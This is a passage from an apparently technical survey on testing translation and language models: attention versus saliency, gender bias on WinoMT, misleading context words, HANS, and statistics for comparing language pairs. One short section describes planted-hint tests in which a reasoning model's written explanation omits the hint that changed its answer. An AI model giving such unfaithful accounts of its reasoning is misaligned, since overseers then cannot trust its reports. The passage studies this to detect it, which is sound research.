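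Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention by itself cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. Their results for content words are more favourable to attention than this suggests. Keeping only the largest weight preserved 83% of content words, so the vector at that one position usually contained enough information to produce the word. Many of the content words preserved under the other changes are also easy to guess from the preceding English. For example, "course", which often follows "of", was preserved in 87% of cases, and "states", which often follows "United", in 73%.

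Some of the preserved words may still have depended on the attention, because counting changed words misses weaker effects. They may also have depended on the same German word even after the attention was moved. In one example, the model translated *verfügbar* as "accessible" while attending mostly to *verfügbar*, and it still wrote "accessible" when Moradi and colleagues moved the attention to *alle* ("everyone"). But *alle* comes immediately before *verfügbar*, so its vector probably contains information about *verfügbar* too, and the model may have relied on *verfügbar* both times. Replacing *verfügbar* in the German sentence would test this, but changing the attention weights cannot.

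The marker that ends a translation stayed the same in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to parts of the network, identified in earlier research, that track length. They advise against using attention to investigate why a translation stops too early.

Setting all attention weights to zero preserved only commas. The paper takes this as evidence that even function words need some information from the source. The result may also reflect the unusual input, since the decoder had never received an empty source vector in training.

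### Attention on tokens with almost no content

A Transformer can learn to receive almost nothing from the source. Each attention head first multiplies the encoder's vectors by a learned matrix, and the results are called value vectors. The head then adds up the value vectors, weighted by attention:

zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ

Here αₜⱼ is the attention on source position j at step t, and vⱼ is the value vector at that position. The decoder adds the combined output of the heads to its representation of the words already written. A large weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

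Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.10 to *Kollegen* ("colleagues"), whose value vector has length 1. The end-of-sentence token contributes a vector of length 0.018 and *Kollegen* one of length 0.10. A reader who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the end-of-sentence token contributed more. The total contribution from the source is also small, with a length of at most 0.118, compared with 1 if *Kollegen* had received all the attention.

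Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this pattern in their German–English Transformer. Much of its attention fell on the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark, and the end-of-sentence token's value vectors were almost zero in length in every head. Links to these two tokens made up 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer when they matched attention with the word about to be written, and 38.7% when they matched it with the word just written. The first figure is more relevant to explaining predictions, because it concerns the word the model is choosing.

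These errors can show when the model is using little of the German. In the sentence about "ladies and gentlemen", the attention for "gentlemen" fell largely on the final tokens, and the vector passed to the decoder was short. In the noise test described earlier, "gentlemen" also depended heavily on the preceding English. A comparison with an alignment would count this attention as an error, but the weights correctly indicate that the model relied little on the source at that step.

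The pattern also holds for types of word across the test set. The model put more than half its attention on the final tokens for 49.1% of adpositions (mostly prepositions), compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that function words depend less on the source, but function words vary. The model attended mainly to the final tokens for only 9.4% of determiners (words such as "the") and 4.5% of auxiliary verbs, compared with 24% of nouns.

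When Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model from five random starting points, the token with the near-zero value vector was the final punctuation mark in one run and the end-of-sentence token in the others. If we took attention weights as a sign of reliance, we would conclude that one model depended on the final punctuation mark and the others on the end-of-sentence token. The value vectors show that the models had learned the same behaviour with different tokens. A tester who wants to exclude such tokens should therefore measure each model's value vectors, because a fixed list could miss the relevant token.

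Ferrando and Costa-jussà also set the attention on the two final tokens to zero and took the largest remaining weight. AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3 for the word about to be written, and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the word just written, so the largest remaining weight was often on a corresponding word. Masking could not correct every error, because some English words have no German counterpart and any link for them is wrong.

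The explanation for this behavior rests mainly on correlations between attention, value vectors and the noise test. Editing the German source and the English prefix could test it directly. If it is right, replacing *Kollegen* in the German while keeping the prefix "ladies and" fixed should have little effect on "gentlemen", while replacing "ladies" in the prefix should have a much larger effect.

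Large language models can also concentrate attention on one token, but researchers have explained it differently. *Salute the Classic* reports that its Llama 2 model concentrated attention on the German word *in*, and interprets that word as an anchor, a token in which the model has gathered information from the rest of the sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's explanation is almost the opposite, that the favoured token contains hardly any information.

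The attention weights look the same whether *in* is an anchor or the model is ignoring the source, but the value vectors at *in* should be close to zero only if the model is ignoring the source. Replacing those vectors with zeros would be a stronger test, because it should noticeably damage the translation only if *in* is an anchor. *Salute the Classic* reports neither test, so the anchor explanation is only a hypothesis for this model.

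### Do alignment errors go with translation errors?

If a model relies on the wrong source word, it should translate less accurately. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined this for German–English and Chinese–English Transformers. Its authors are a different group from the Li and colleagues who removed words from film reviews.

They first checked whether attention could supply the alignments. In their six-layer German–English model, AER for attention ranged from 54.0 in the fourth layer to 94.0 in the last. A simple statistic of how often two words occur in the same sentence pairs, which doesn't use the model, had an AER of 53.0. They matched attention only with the word about to be written, which makes attention look worse than the later reading would.

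They therefore derived alignments by removing single source words, a method they call prediction difference. They replaced each source word's embedding with zeros in turn and linked each target word to the source word whose removal lowered its probability most. This lowered AER to 42.8 for German–English. A wrong link here means the model depended most on a source word that annotators had not linked, so it is more direct evidence of what the model relies on than a wrong attention peak is.

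Li and colleagues then compared error rates for correctly and wrongly linked words in two ways. First, they gave the model the reference translation up to a certain word and counted an error if the model's most probable next word differed from the reference. Second, they had the model translate without the reference and counted each reference word missing from its translation as an error.

| | Error rate, right link | Error rate, wrong link |
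|---|---|---|
| German–English, reference prefix | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| German–English, free translation | 23.8% | 40.1% |
| Chinese–English, reference prefix | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Chinese–English, free translation | 31.7% | 40.7% |

Wrongly linked words had a higher error rate in every comparison. The difference was larger for words that depended mainly on the source than for words that depended mainly on the prefix. For German–English with a reference prefix, it was 14.0 percentage points for source-dependent words and 6.0 for prefix-dependent words.

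Some wrong links do not indicate a problem. In a Chinese sentence meaning "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", no word corresponds to "a". The method linked "a" to the Chinese for "navigator", but the model depended more on the English "is". Li and colleagues could identify such words and leave them unlinked by comparing the influence of the source with that of the prefix, the English words already generated.

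Li and colleagues suggest that wrong alignments cause translation errors, but a low probability for the reference word could cause both. Suppose the model gives the reference word a probability of only 0.01. Removing a source word can lower that probability by at most 0.01, so tiny fluctuations may determine which source word the reference word is aligned with. The model also gives some other word a higher probability, which counts as a translation error.

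Two of their results fit this explanation. AER generally fell as the probability of the reference word rose. AER for prediction difference was 20.4 on 200 Chinese–English translations generated by the model, better than fast-align's 25.2. It had been 41.8 on reference translations, although the two sets of links are not directly comparable. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing correctly and wrongly linked words to which the model gave similar probabilities.

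The Edinburgh model translated well although its attention matched fast-align for only 14.9% of words. This doesn't conflict with the findings above, because Li and colleagues' error rates depend on links from prediction difference, and the model might have had good links by that measure.

### Attention and saliency in speech models

More recently, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared encoder–decoder attention with saliency in models that transcribe or translate recorded speech, using English and Italian. Their saliency method, SPES, hides random parts of the spectrogram (a map of the sound's energy by time and frequency) 20,000 times and records how much the probabilities of each output word change.

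They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. They preferred it to Kendall's τ because τ compares rankings, which are sensitive to the arbitrary order of unimportant parts of the input. The table shows the correlations for two models, with attention averaged over all heads and layers. The squared correlations are in brackets.

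| Task | 474 million parameters | 878 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English speech recognition | 0.633 (0.40) | 0.621 (0.39) |
| English–Italian translation | 0.549 (0.30) | 0.551 (0.30) |
| Italian speech recognition | 0.539 (0.29) | 0.544 (0.30) |
| Italian–English translation | 0.485 (0.24) | 0.492 (0.24) |

Papi and colleagues read these correlations as percentages and concluded that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the relevance of the input. This reading is not justified. The share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line can predict from the other is the square of the correlation, so attention predicts about 24% to 40% of the variation in saliency. These figures are approximate because each correlation is an average over many recordings.

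Even the squared correlation does not measure what share of the relevant input gets attention. Suppose a recording has four segments, two equally relevant and two irrelevant, and all the attention is on one of the relevant ones. Half of the relevant segments get attention, the correlation is 0.58 and its square is 0.33. If we add 96 silent segments with no attention or saliency, that share is still half, but the correlation rises to 0.70 and its square to 0.49.

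The correlations can still be compared with each other. Papi and colleagues repeated the analysis with saliency scores for the encoder's output vectors instead of the sound. These scores correlated more strongly with attention in every case, and for a smaller model trained only on English speech recognition, the correlation rose from 0.577 to 0.752. This is further evidence that attention describes what the decoder takes from the encoder better than it describes which parts of the input matter.

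Papi and colleagues also tested the explanations by deletion, which removes the highest-ranked parts of the input first and measures how quickly the output gets worse. On English speech recognition with the smaller model, attention scored 41.2 and the full saliency maps scored 91.3, where higher is better. Most of this gap comes from the level of detail, because attention can only rank moments in time, while the full maps also pick out frequencies. Reducing the saliency maps to moments in time, which makes the comparison fair, lowered their score to 52.9.

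That comparison may still favour saliency somewhat, because SPES calculates its scores by replacing parts of the spectrogram with zeros, and the deletion test does the same. Attention is also much faster to obtain. For the smaller model, generating the transcripts and extracting the attention took about two and a half minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours. A tester can therefore use attention to choose which parts of an input to edit first, but still has to make the edits to find out whether the model relies on those parts.

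## Spurious cues that sensitivity tests have found

The librarian sentence comes from WinoMT, a 2019 challenge set for testing gender in translation. Each of its 3,888 English sentences names a person by occupation and uses a pronoun to show the person's gender. Two subsets, with 1,584 sentences each, contain the same occupations with different pronouns. In the stereotypical subset, the pronoun matches the gender of most Americans in that occupation, as when "she" refers to a librarian. The anti-stereotypical subset uses the other pronoun.

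Manna and colleagues took their minimal pairs from these two subsets. They scored the three models' translations with two programs. One matched each occupation with its Italian translation, and the other identified the grammatical gender of the Italian word. If the second program found no gender, they counted the translation as an error.

### Minimal Pair Accuracy

Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA) is the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender, whereas ordinary accuracy counts each sentence separately. On balanced pairs, a model that always chooses the masculine or always follows the stereotype has an accuracy of 50% but an MPA of 0%.

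| Model | Accuracy, stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Both right (MPA) | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.12% | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| NLLB-200 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.24% | 61.7% | 8.0% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.45% | 53.7% | 7.9% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. Adding the two accuracies double-counts the pairs with both translations right, so mBART gets exactly one right in 76.6 + 54.0 − 2 × 38.45 = 53.7% of pairs. Getting exactly one right is the most common result for all three models, and is what a model that ignores the pronoun would produce.

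A model that chose the gender at random would get both genders right in 25% of pairs, for an MPA of 25%, and reverse them in another 25%, giving the masculine for "she" and the feminine for "he". The last column is an upper limit on reversals, since it also includes translations with no identifiable gender. NLLB-200's MPA of 30.24% is not far above chance, but it reversed the genders in at most 8% of pairs, so it does respond to the pronoun. OPUS-MT got both genders right in 6% of pairs and reversed them in at most 16%, so these scores cannot rule out that its few correct pairs came from general instability. Reporting reversals separately from unidentified genders would show whether they did.

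### The masculine default

The scores can also be split by occupation. In the anti-stereotypical subset, "he" always refers to someone in an occupation held mostly by women, and "she" to someone in an occupation held mostly by men. Each group makes up half the pairs, so its MPA can be calculated from Manna and colleagues' breakdown of the correct pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mostly women, "she" | Mostly women, "he" | Mostly women, MPA | Mostly men, "he" | Mostly men, "she" | Mostly men, MPA |
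|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 34.1 | 59.1 | 10.1 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 41.8 | 87.4 | 24.2 | 18.7 |
| mBART | 61.0 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 92.2 | 35.9 | 29.3 |

Translation models follow "he" against a female stereotype much more often than they follow "she" against a male one. When "she" referred to a mechanic, for example, none of the models wrote *la meccanica*. The models were also more accurate when "he" contradicted the stereotype than when "she" matched it. Stereotypes alone cannot explain that result, so the models must also be biased toward masculine forms in general.

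A model might get only one sentence in a pair right because some feminine forms are rare. The difficulty of the rest of the sentence cannot explain the difference, since the two sentences are otherwise identical. *La meccanica*, for example, is also the Italian name for the science of mechanics, so a model may have rarely seen it refer to a woman. A tester could check whether rarity is the cause by comparing occupations whose masculine and feminine forms are about equally common in the training data.

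The model may also link the pronoun to the wrong person. WinoMT sentences mention two people, and in the earlier sentence about the cook and the housekeeper, a model could link "he" to the cook. Its translation of "housekeeper" would then count as a gender error even though the model had used the pronoun.

Renduchintala and Williams (2021), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, removed the possibility of confusing two people. They wrote a small grammar that generates sentences such as "My sister is a carpenter" and "That nurse is a funny man", in which the gendered word can only refer to the person with the occupation. When translating into Italian, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model M2M-100 chose the right gender in 53% of cases and the wrong one in 25%. The other 22% were inconclusive, mostly because of other translation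 errors. Accuracy was higher for men than for women in every language they tested. The masculine default therefore does not depend on this confusion, although it may still cause some of the errors on WinoMT.

### Attention to the pronoun

Manna and colleagues also measured the attention from the occupation noun to the pronoun in each model's encoder. They chose the encoder's self-attention because the pronoun comes after the noun, and when the decoder generates the Italian noun, its self-attention covers only the Italian words before it. Attention from the decoder to the encoder showed no notable pattern.

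The sentences averaged about 13 words, so evenly spread attention would give each word a weight of about 0.08. In OPUS-MT, one head in the second layer gave weights well above this level. NLLB-200 and mBART had at least two such heads, in deeper layers. A few heads concentrated their attention on feminine pronouns, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more scattered, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART.

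This difference may be due to stereotypes rather than gender. Manna and colleagues analysed only pairs that the model translated correctly, and 82% of OPUS-MT's correct pairs involve occupations held mostly by women. In those pairs, "she" is always the stereotypical pronoun and "he" the anti-stereotypical one. They acknowledge this imbalance. Because they left out the failed pairs, we also cannot tell whether the same heads attend to the pronoun just as strongly when the model gets the gender wrong.

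### Gender in decoder-only models

In their 2026 study, Manna and colleagues applied the test to three decoder-only models. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model, and TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on monolingual text and translated sentences. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of instructions and good responses for translation tasks.

They also measured each model's default by replacing the pronouns with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". They call the resulting split between masculine and feminine translations the model's Prior Bias, excluding translations with no identifiable gender. The table gives percentages, with MPA by occupation calculated as before.

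| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPA | 13.1 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| MPA, occupations held mostly by women | 19.2 | 19.0 | 37.0 |
| MPA, occupations held mostly by men | 7.0 | 5.6 | 36.4 |
| Accuracy for men, full set | 80.8 | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Accuracy for women, full set | 23.3 | 22.6 | 52.0 |
| Masculine translations with "they" | 85.3 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| No gender identified, full set | 9.4 | 10.3 | 12.8 |

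Further training on translation data did not help, but instruction tuning tripled MPA and removed the gap between the two groups of occupations. It also lowered accuracy for men. TowerInstruct still scored slightly below mBART's 38.45%.

Prior Bias helps to separate a weaker default from a stronger response to the pronoun. Llama 2's translations were feminine 14.7% of the time with "they" and about 26% of the time with "she" (assuming that unidentified genders were equally common for "he" and "she"). For TowerInstruct, the shares were 24.8% and about 60%. Its default was weaker than Llama 2's, but most of the improvement came from a stronger response to "she".

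A masculine translation of "they" is not an error, since Italian conventionally uses the masculine when a person's gender is unknown. The model might also treat "they" as plural, in which case the sentence tests something else. Prior Bias therefore describes what a model does by default, not how often it is wrong.

TowerInstruct received its instructions in a chat format and the other models received plain text, so the format may account for some of the difference between them. The scoring programs lower MPA. If they cannot identify a gender in 12.8% of translations, even a perfect model would score at most about 87%.

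The attention results show that attending to a cue is different from using it. When the model wrote the occupation in Italian, one head in layer 15 gave feminine pronouns a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight was at most 0.04 when the models wrote the other person's occupation, so the head responded to the relationship between the pronoun and the noun. But most of the increase came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, and TowerBase's MPA was no higher than Llama 2's.

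Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to locate the pronoun from the translation data and to use it from instruction tuning. This is plausible, but the attention weights come only from correctly translated pairs, while MPA covers all pairs. One could test the explanation directly by copying that head's output from the "she" sentence into the "he" sentence and checking whether the Italian noun becomes feminine.

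These models are several generations old, but newer systems make at least some of the same errors. In September 2025, ChatGPT still made the housekeeper error described earlier, and it used the masculine form for a farmer referred to as "she". Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Context words that suggest the wrong meaning

Google Translate once rendered "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" with *in der heißen Quelle*, which means a pool of hot water. When "hot" was removed, it correctly chose the season. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) suspected that models learn such errors from words that often occur together in the training data, and tested whether they could predict the errors from those data alone.

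They collected English nouns with unrelated meanings that have different German translations. For every training sentence with one of these nouns, the German translation showed which meaning was intended. They then counted how often each other English word occurred with each meaning. They call these context words attractors, and they defined a sentence's bias towards a meaning as the average of its words' counts:

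bias(S, m) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ count(wᵢ, m)

S is the sentence, |S| is its number of words, and count(wᵢ, m) is how often word wᵢ occurred with meaning m in training. The ambiguous noun itself counts as zero. The strongest bias towards a wrong meaning, minus the bias towards the right one, predicts how likely an error is.

Suppose that "hot" occurred 500 times with the water source and 20 times with the season, that "1988" occurred 30 times with the season and never with the water source, and that each of the other words occurred equally often with both. The difference for the ten-word sentence is (500 − 20 − 30)/10 = 45, which points to the water source. Without "hot", it is −30/9 ≈ −3.3, which points to the season.

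Emelin and colleagues trained a Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional model on film subtitles and another three on news. To see how well the bias predicts errors, they compared every wrongly translated sentence with every correctly translated one. Their correlation is the share of comparisons in which the wrongly translated sentence has the higher bias, minus the share in which it has the lower. If there are no ties, a value of 0.70 means that the wrongly translated sentence has the higher bias in about 85% of comparisons. The table also gives the correlation from a second experiment, in which they inserted attractors into sentences.

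| Training data and model | Errors in existing sentences | Errors after inserting an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, Transformer | 0.708 | 0.438 |
| Subtitles, LSTM | 0.690 | 0.375 |
| Subtitles, convolutional | 0.723 | 0.325 |
| News, Transformer | 0.687 | 0.264 |
| News, LSTM | 0.725 | 0.316 |
| News, convolutional | 0.731 | 0.328 |

Sentence length, by contrast, had almost no correlation with errors. On random sentences, the models translated up to 96% of the ambiguous nouns correctly. On the 3,000 sentences with the highest bias, the Transformers, which did best, were wrong in 18% to 23% of cases. Across all the models, the error rate on these sentences was up to 6.1 times the rate on random ones.

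So far, this evidence is only a correlation, and rare meanings could explain much of it. A common meaning appears in more training sentences, so its context words have higher counts. A model may choose the common meaning whatever the context. When Emelin and colleagues instead selected the sentences with the rarest meanings, 73% of the subtitle sentences and 64% of the news sentences they selected were also among the high-bias sentences.

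Models do have such defaults. *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information* (Campolungo, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google Translate and DeepL translated "The energy comes from a distant plant" into Italian with *pianta*, which means a living plant. The word "energy" should have pointed to a power plant, so this error looks more like a preference for the common meaning than a response to a misleading word. As with the masculine default, the model responds too weakly to a useful cue.

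### Inserting the misleading word

In their second experiment, Emelin and colleagues inserted or replaced an adjective in a sentence without changing the intended meaning of the ambiguous noun. They counted a change as a success only if the model had translated the noun correctly before and then switched to the meaning that the adjective suggests. For instance, inserting "large" before "boot" made a model translate the boot of a car as *Stiefel*, a boot for the foot.

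Several filters kept the sentences natural and their meaning clear:

- A German language model had to guess the right meaning from the rest of the human translation.
- Adjectives placed before the ambiguous noun had to have occurred with its intended meaning in training. This kept "flying" away from baseball bats.
- An English language model had to find the new sentence nearly as predictable as the original.

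Changes next to the ambiguous noun worked best. For each type of training data, Emelin and colleagues chose 10,000 such changes with the strongest attractors, and between 4.62% and 24.39% of them succeeded, depending on the model and the data. The subtitle models were more vulnerable than the news models. These rates are modest, but the criterion is strict, since other damage to the translation did not count.

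Randomly chosen insertions are a partial control because they also add an adjective, but usually one that is a weaker attractor. Insertions of the strongest attractors succeeded up to 4.25 times as often as random ones. A stricter control would use the same sentence and insert an equally common adjective that is no more associated with one meaning than the other.

Inserting the adjective did not make the meaning noticeably harder for people to work out. Two bilingual judges, asked to choose the intended meaning in 1,000 altered sentences and 1,000 unaltered ones from the high-bias set, were wrong in 11.23% of the altered sentences and 11.45% of the others. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore occur in sentences that people also misread. The judges rated the altered sentences slightly less natural, at 3.94 out of 5 compared with 4.18, but they agreed poorly on these ratings.

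The specific failures varied a great deal between models. Emelin and colleagues retrained each Transformer from different random starting values and compared the insertions that misled the two versions. Of the insertions that misled at least one version, only 25.2% misled both for subtitles and 12.4% for news. If each version of the subtitle model failed on 1,000 insertions, about 400 would mislead both. A strong attractor therefore makes an error more likely, but it does not determine which sentences a particular model will get wrong. Repeating the test on several training runs would help show whether a failure can be attributed to the training data.

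Training can reduce this bias. Campolungo and colleagues trained a model on each sentence twice, with and without a label for the ambiguous word's meaning, and penalised differences between its predictions for the two versions. The model then needed no labels when translating. It was less biased towards common meanings and had higher BLEU scores in three language pairs.

### Word overlap in inference tasks

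Researchers had already found a similar problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by using the passive construction, or by using only the fact that every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. If it relies on the shared words, it will also wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

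McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that this shortcut usually works in MNLI, a widely used training set. Of the examples whose first sentence contains all the words of the second, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the shortcut.

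The HANS test set has 30,000 examples generated from templates. In every example, the first sentence contains all the words of the second, but the second follows from the first in only half of the examples. A model that always answers that it follows would score 50% overall, much as a model that always chooses the masculine does on WinoMT.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading Transformer of the time. All four did well on ordinary MNLI examples and accepted nearly all the valid inferences in HANS. On the invalid ones, their accuracy was usually below 10%. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the models erred consistently in one direction. BERT correctly rejected 39% of inferences like the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swapped the subject and object.

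The templates exclude two other explanations. Every noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model could not use general knowledge about who is likely to do what. Where an example depended on a particular use of a verb, McCoy and colleagues chose verbs that appeared in that use at least 50 times in the training data, so unfamiliarity with that use is an unlikely cause.

Because all HANS examples have complete word overlap, HANS alone can't show whether a model relies on overlap or tends to accept any inference between short, artificial sentences. A useful control would replace one word of the conclusion, for example changing "The actor paid the judge" to "The actor paid the banker". A model that relies on overlap should then reject the inference, while a model that accepts everything would still accept it.

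The test also does not show whether the training data or the design of the models caused the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of it to the data. Other research had found that BERT handles subject–verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects, and adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the errors less severe.

### Answer order, length and planted hints

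The same designs can test language models that judge other models' answers. When a model's task is to pick the better of two answers to a question, the tester shows it each pair twice and swaps the order the second time. Only the order changes, so a difference in quality cannot explain a change of verdict.

In an invented example with 200 pairs, the judge picks the same answer in both orders for 140 pairs. It picks whichever answer comes first in 48 pairs and whichever comes second in 12. A judge with no preference for either position would split these 60 pairs about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. A system whose answers always came first would win 36 more of the 200 pairs than if its answers always came second, a difference of 18 percentage points.

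Length is harder to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. The tester can pad an answer with sentences that only repeat what it already says, and use a rewording that keeps the original length as the control edit. If the judge prefers the padded version but not the reworded one, added information cannot be the reason. The judge might still be responding to the repetition, for example because it makes the main point clearer, so the tester should try several kinds of padding.

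Planted hints test whether a reasoning model's written explanation mentions what changed its answer. The tester first asks multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeats them with a note suggesting a wrong option that the model did not choose. The hint should be wrong because a model could verify a correct one and change its answer for a good reason.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions with four options each. After the hint, it switches to the suggested option in 100 cases and to each of the other two options in 10 cases. General instability could account for about 10 of the 100 switches, leaving about 90 that the hint caused. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 30 of the 100 cases, the remaining 70 include at least about 60 in which the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it.

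Such a result would show that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not why. The model might have been trained to write explanations that look like ordinary solutions, or the hint might have affected the answer through computations that the text does not reflect. Even reasoning that mentions the hint could be unfaithful, because it could dismiss the hint while the final answer still follows it.

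## Telling a language-pair bias from noise and confounding

Suppose a sensitivity test produces more failures for English–Russian than for English–German. The cause may be the languages, chance, or another difference between the models, such as the amount of training data. Before attributing the failure to the language pair, a tester should check that it recurs across many sentences and several training runs, that the tested edit causes it more often than a control edit does, and that it is less common in comparable pairs. Koehn and Knowles examined only one model for each pair, so their results don't show whether the off-by-one attention in the German–English model would recur in other training runs.

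### Subtracting the effect of the control edit

In a hypothetical example, language pairs A and B each have 1,000 source sentences, and every sentence contains an ambiguous noun. The tested edit inserts an adjective associated with the wrong meaning of the noun, and the control edit inserts a neutral adjective in the same place. Neither edit should change the noun's translation. The table gives invented counts of the sentences in which that translation changes.

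| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after the tested edit | 120 (12%) | 90 (9%) |
| Changes after the control edit | 100 (10%) | 30 (3%) |
| Corrected effect | 2 points | 6 points |
| Changes after both edits | 40 | 20 |
| Changes only after the tested edit | 80 | 70 |
| Changes only after the control edit | 60 | 10 |

After correction for the effect of a neutral adjective, the effect of the misleading meaning is three times as large in pair B as in pair A, even though pair A has the higher raw rate. Pair A's model is almost as unstable after a neutral adjective as after a misleading one, so only 2 of its 12 points can be due to the misleading meaning.

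Each sentence received both edits, so the tester can use a paired test. Sentences that change after both edits, or after neither, do not show which edit is more disruptive. McNemar's test therefore uses only the sentences that change after exactly one edit, and checks whether they split about evenly between the two edits. In pair A, 80 of the 140 such sentences changed after the tested edit. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so the effect could be noise. In pair B, the split is 70 to 10, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in a billion tests.

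The same counts give a margin of error. With b for the sentences that change only after the tested edit, c for those that change only after the control edit, and n for all sentences:

effect = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 1.18 points for pair A and 0.87 for pair B. The 95% intervals (±1.96 standard errors) run from −0.3 to 4.3 points for A and from 4.3 to 7.7 for B.

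To claim that the pairs differ, a tester has to test the difference between their effects. Here the difference is 4 points, with a standard error of √(1.18² + 0.87²) = 1.47 and an interval from 1.1 to 6.9. If B's effect had been 3 points with the same standard error, it would still have been significant while A's was not. But the difference would have been 1 point, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.9, which is no evidence that the pairs differ.

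This calculation assumes that the sentences for A and B are unrelated. If both pairs are tested on the same English sentences, a bootstrap is easier. The tester draws 1,000 sentences at random with replacement, keeps all the results for each sentence together, and recalculates the difference. The tester repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. When many sentences share a noun or a template, the tester should draw nouns or templates instead, because one badly translated noun could otherwise count as fifty separate failures.

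### Repeating the test on new training runs

Testing more sentences makes the estimate for one model more precise but does not show whether another model trained the same way would behave the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on the MNLI inference data 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS examples that swap the subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The earlier finding that BERT rejected none of these swaps therefore describes only one training run.

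Gender bias can vary just as widely. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's original training 25 times and used each version to build systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender preference for each of 60 occupations and the real share of women in it. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

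Such variation could easily hide a difference between language pairs or make one appear where there is none. Suppose retraining moves the corrected effect in each pair by a standard deviation of 3 points. If we trained one model per pair, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points, even if the pairs were equally prone to the error. Retraining alone could therefore easily produce the gap of 4 points between pairs A and B. With ten training runs per pair, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3 points.

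Sellam and colleagues extended the bootstrap to include training runs by drawing both the runs and the test examples with replacement. They used it to compare two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns: continuing to train an existing model and starting from scratch. The average bias correlation was 0.256 for continued training and 0.192 for training from scratch. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they varied only the training runs, 0.053 when they varied only the occupations, and 0.132 when they varied both. If they had treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, they would have reported a clear improvement.

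Outside testers cannot retrain a commercial translation system. They can still show that the system has a bias in one language pair, but they cannot tell whether that pair would cause the same bias in other systems.

### Testing many pairs at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where no bias exists. If a tester runs it independently on 20 unbiased pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

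1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) do the same calculation for 100 tests and get a chance of 99.4%. They criticise the common practice of testing each dataset separately and counting the significant results.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 pairs, each p-value must be below 0.0025. This works even when the tests are related, as they are when one multilingual model translates the same sentences into 20 languages. Pair B's effect would pass easily. The difference between A and B, with a p-value of 0.0065, would fail if the tester had picked those two pairs because they differed most. Twenty pairs allow 190 pairwise comparisons, so the threshold would then be 0.05/190, or 0.00026.

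A tester may want to know how many language pairs have a bias. To test whether at least three out of 20 do, the tester can multiply the third-smallest p-value by 18. If at most two pairs were biased, at least 18 would be unbiased, and the third-smallest p-value could not be below the smallest among those 18. A tester who claims at least three biased pairs only when the product is below 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of making the claim falsely. Dror and colleagues recommend this kind of count for datasets that may depend on each other.

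### Amount and content of the training data

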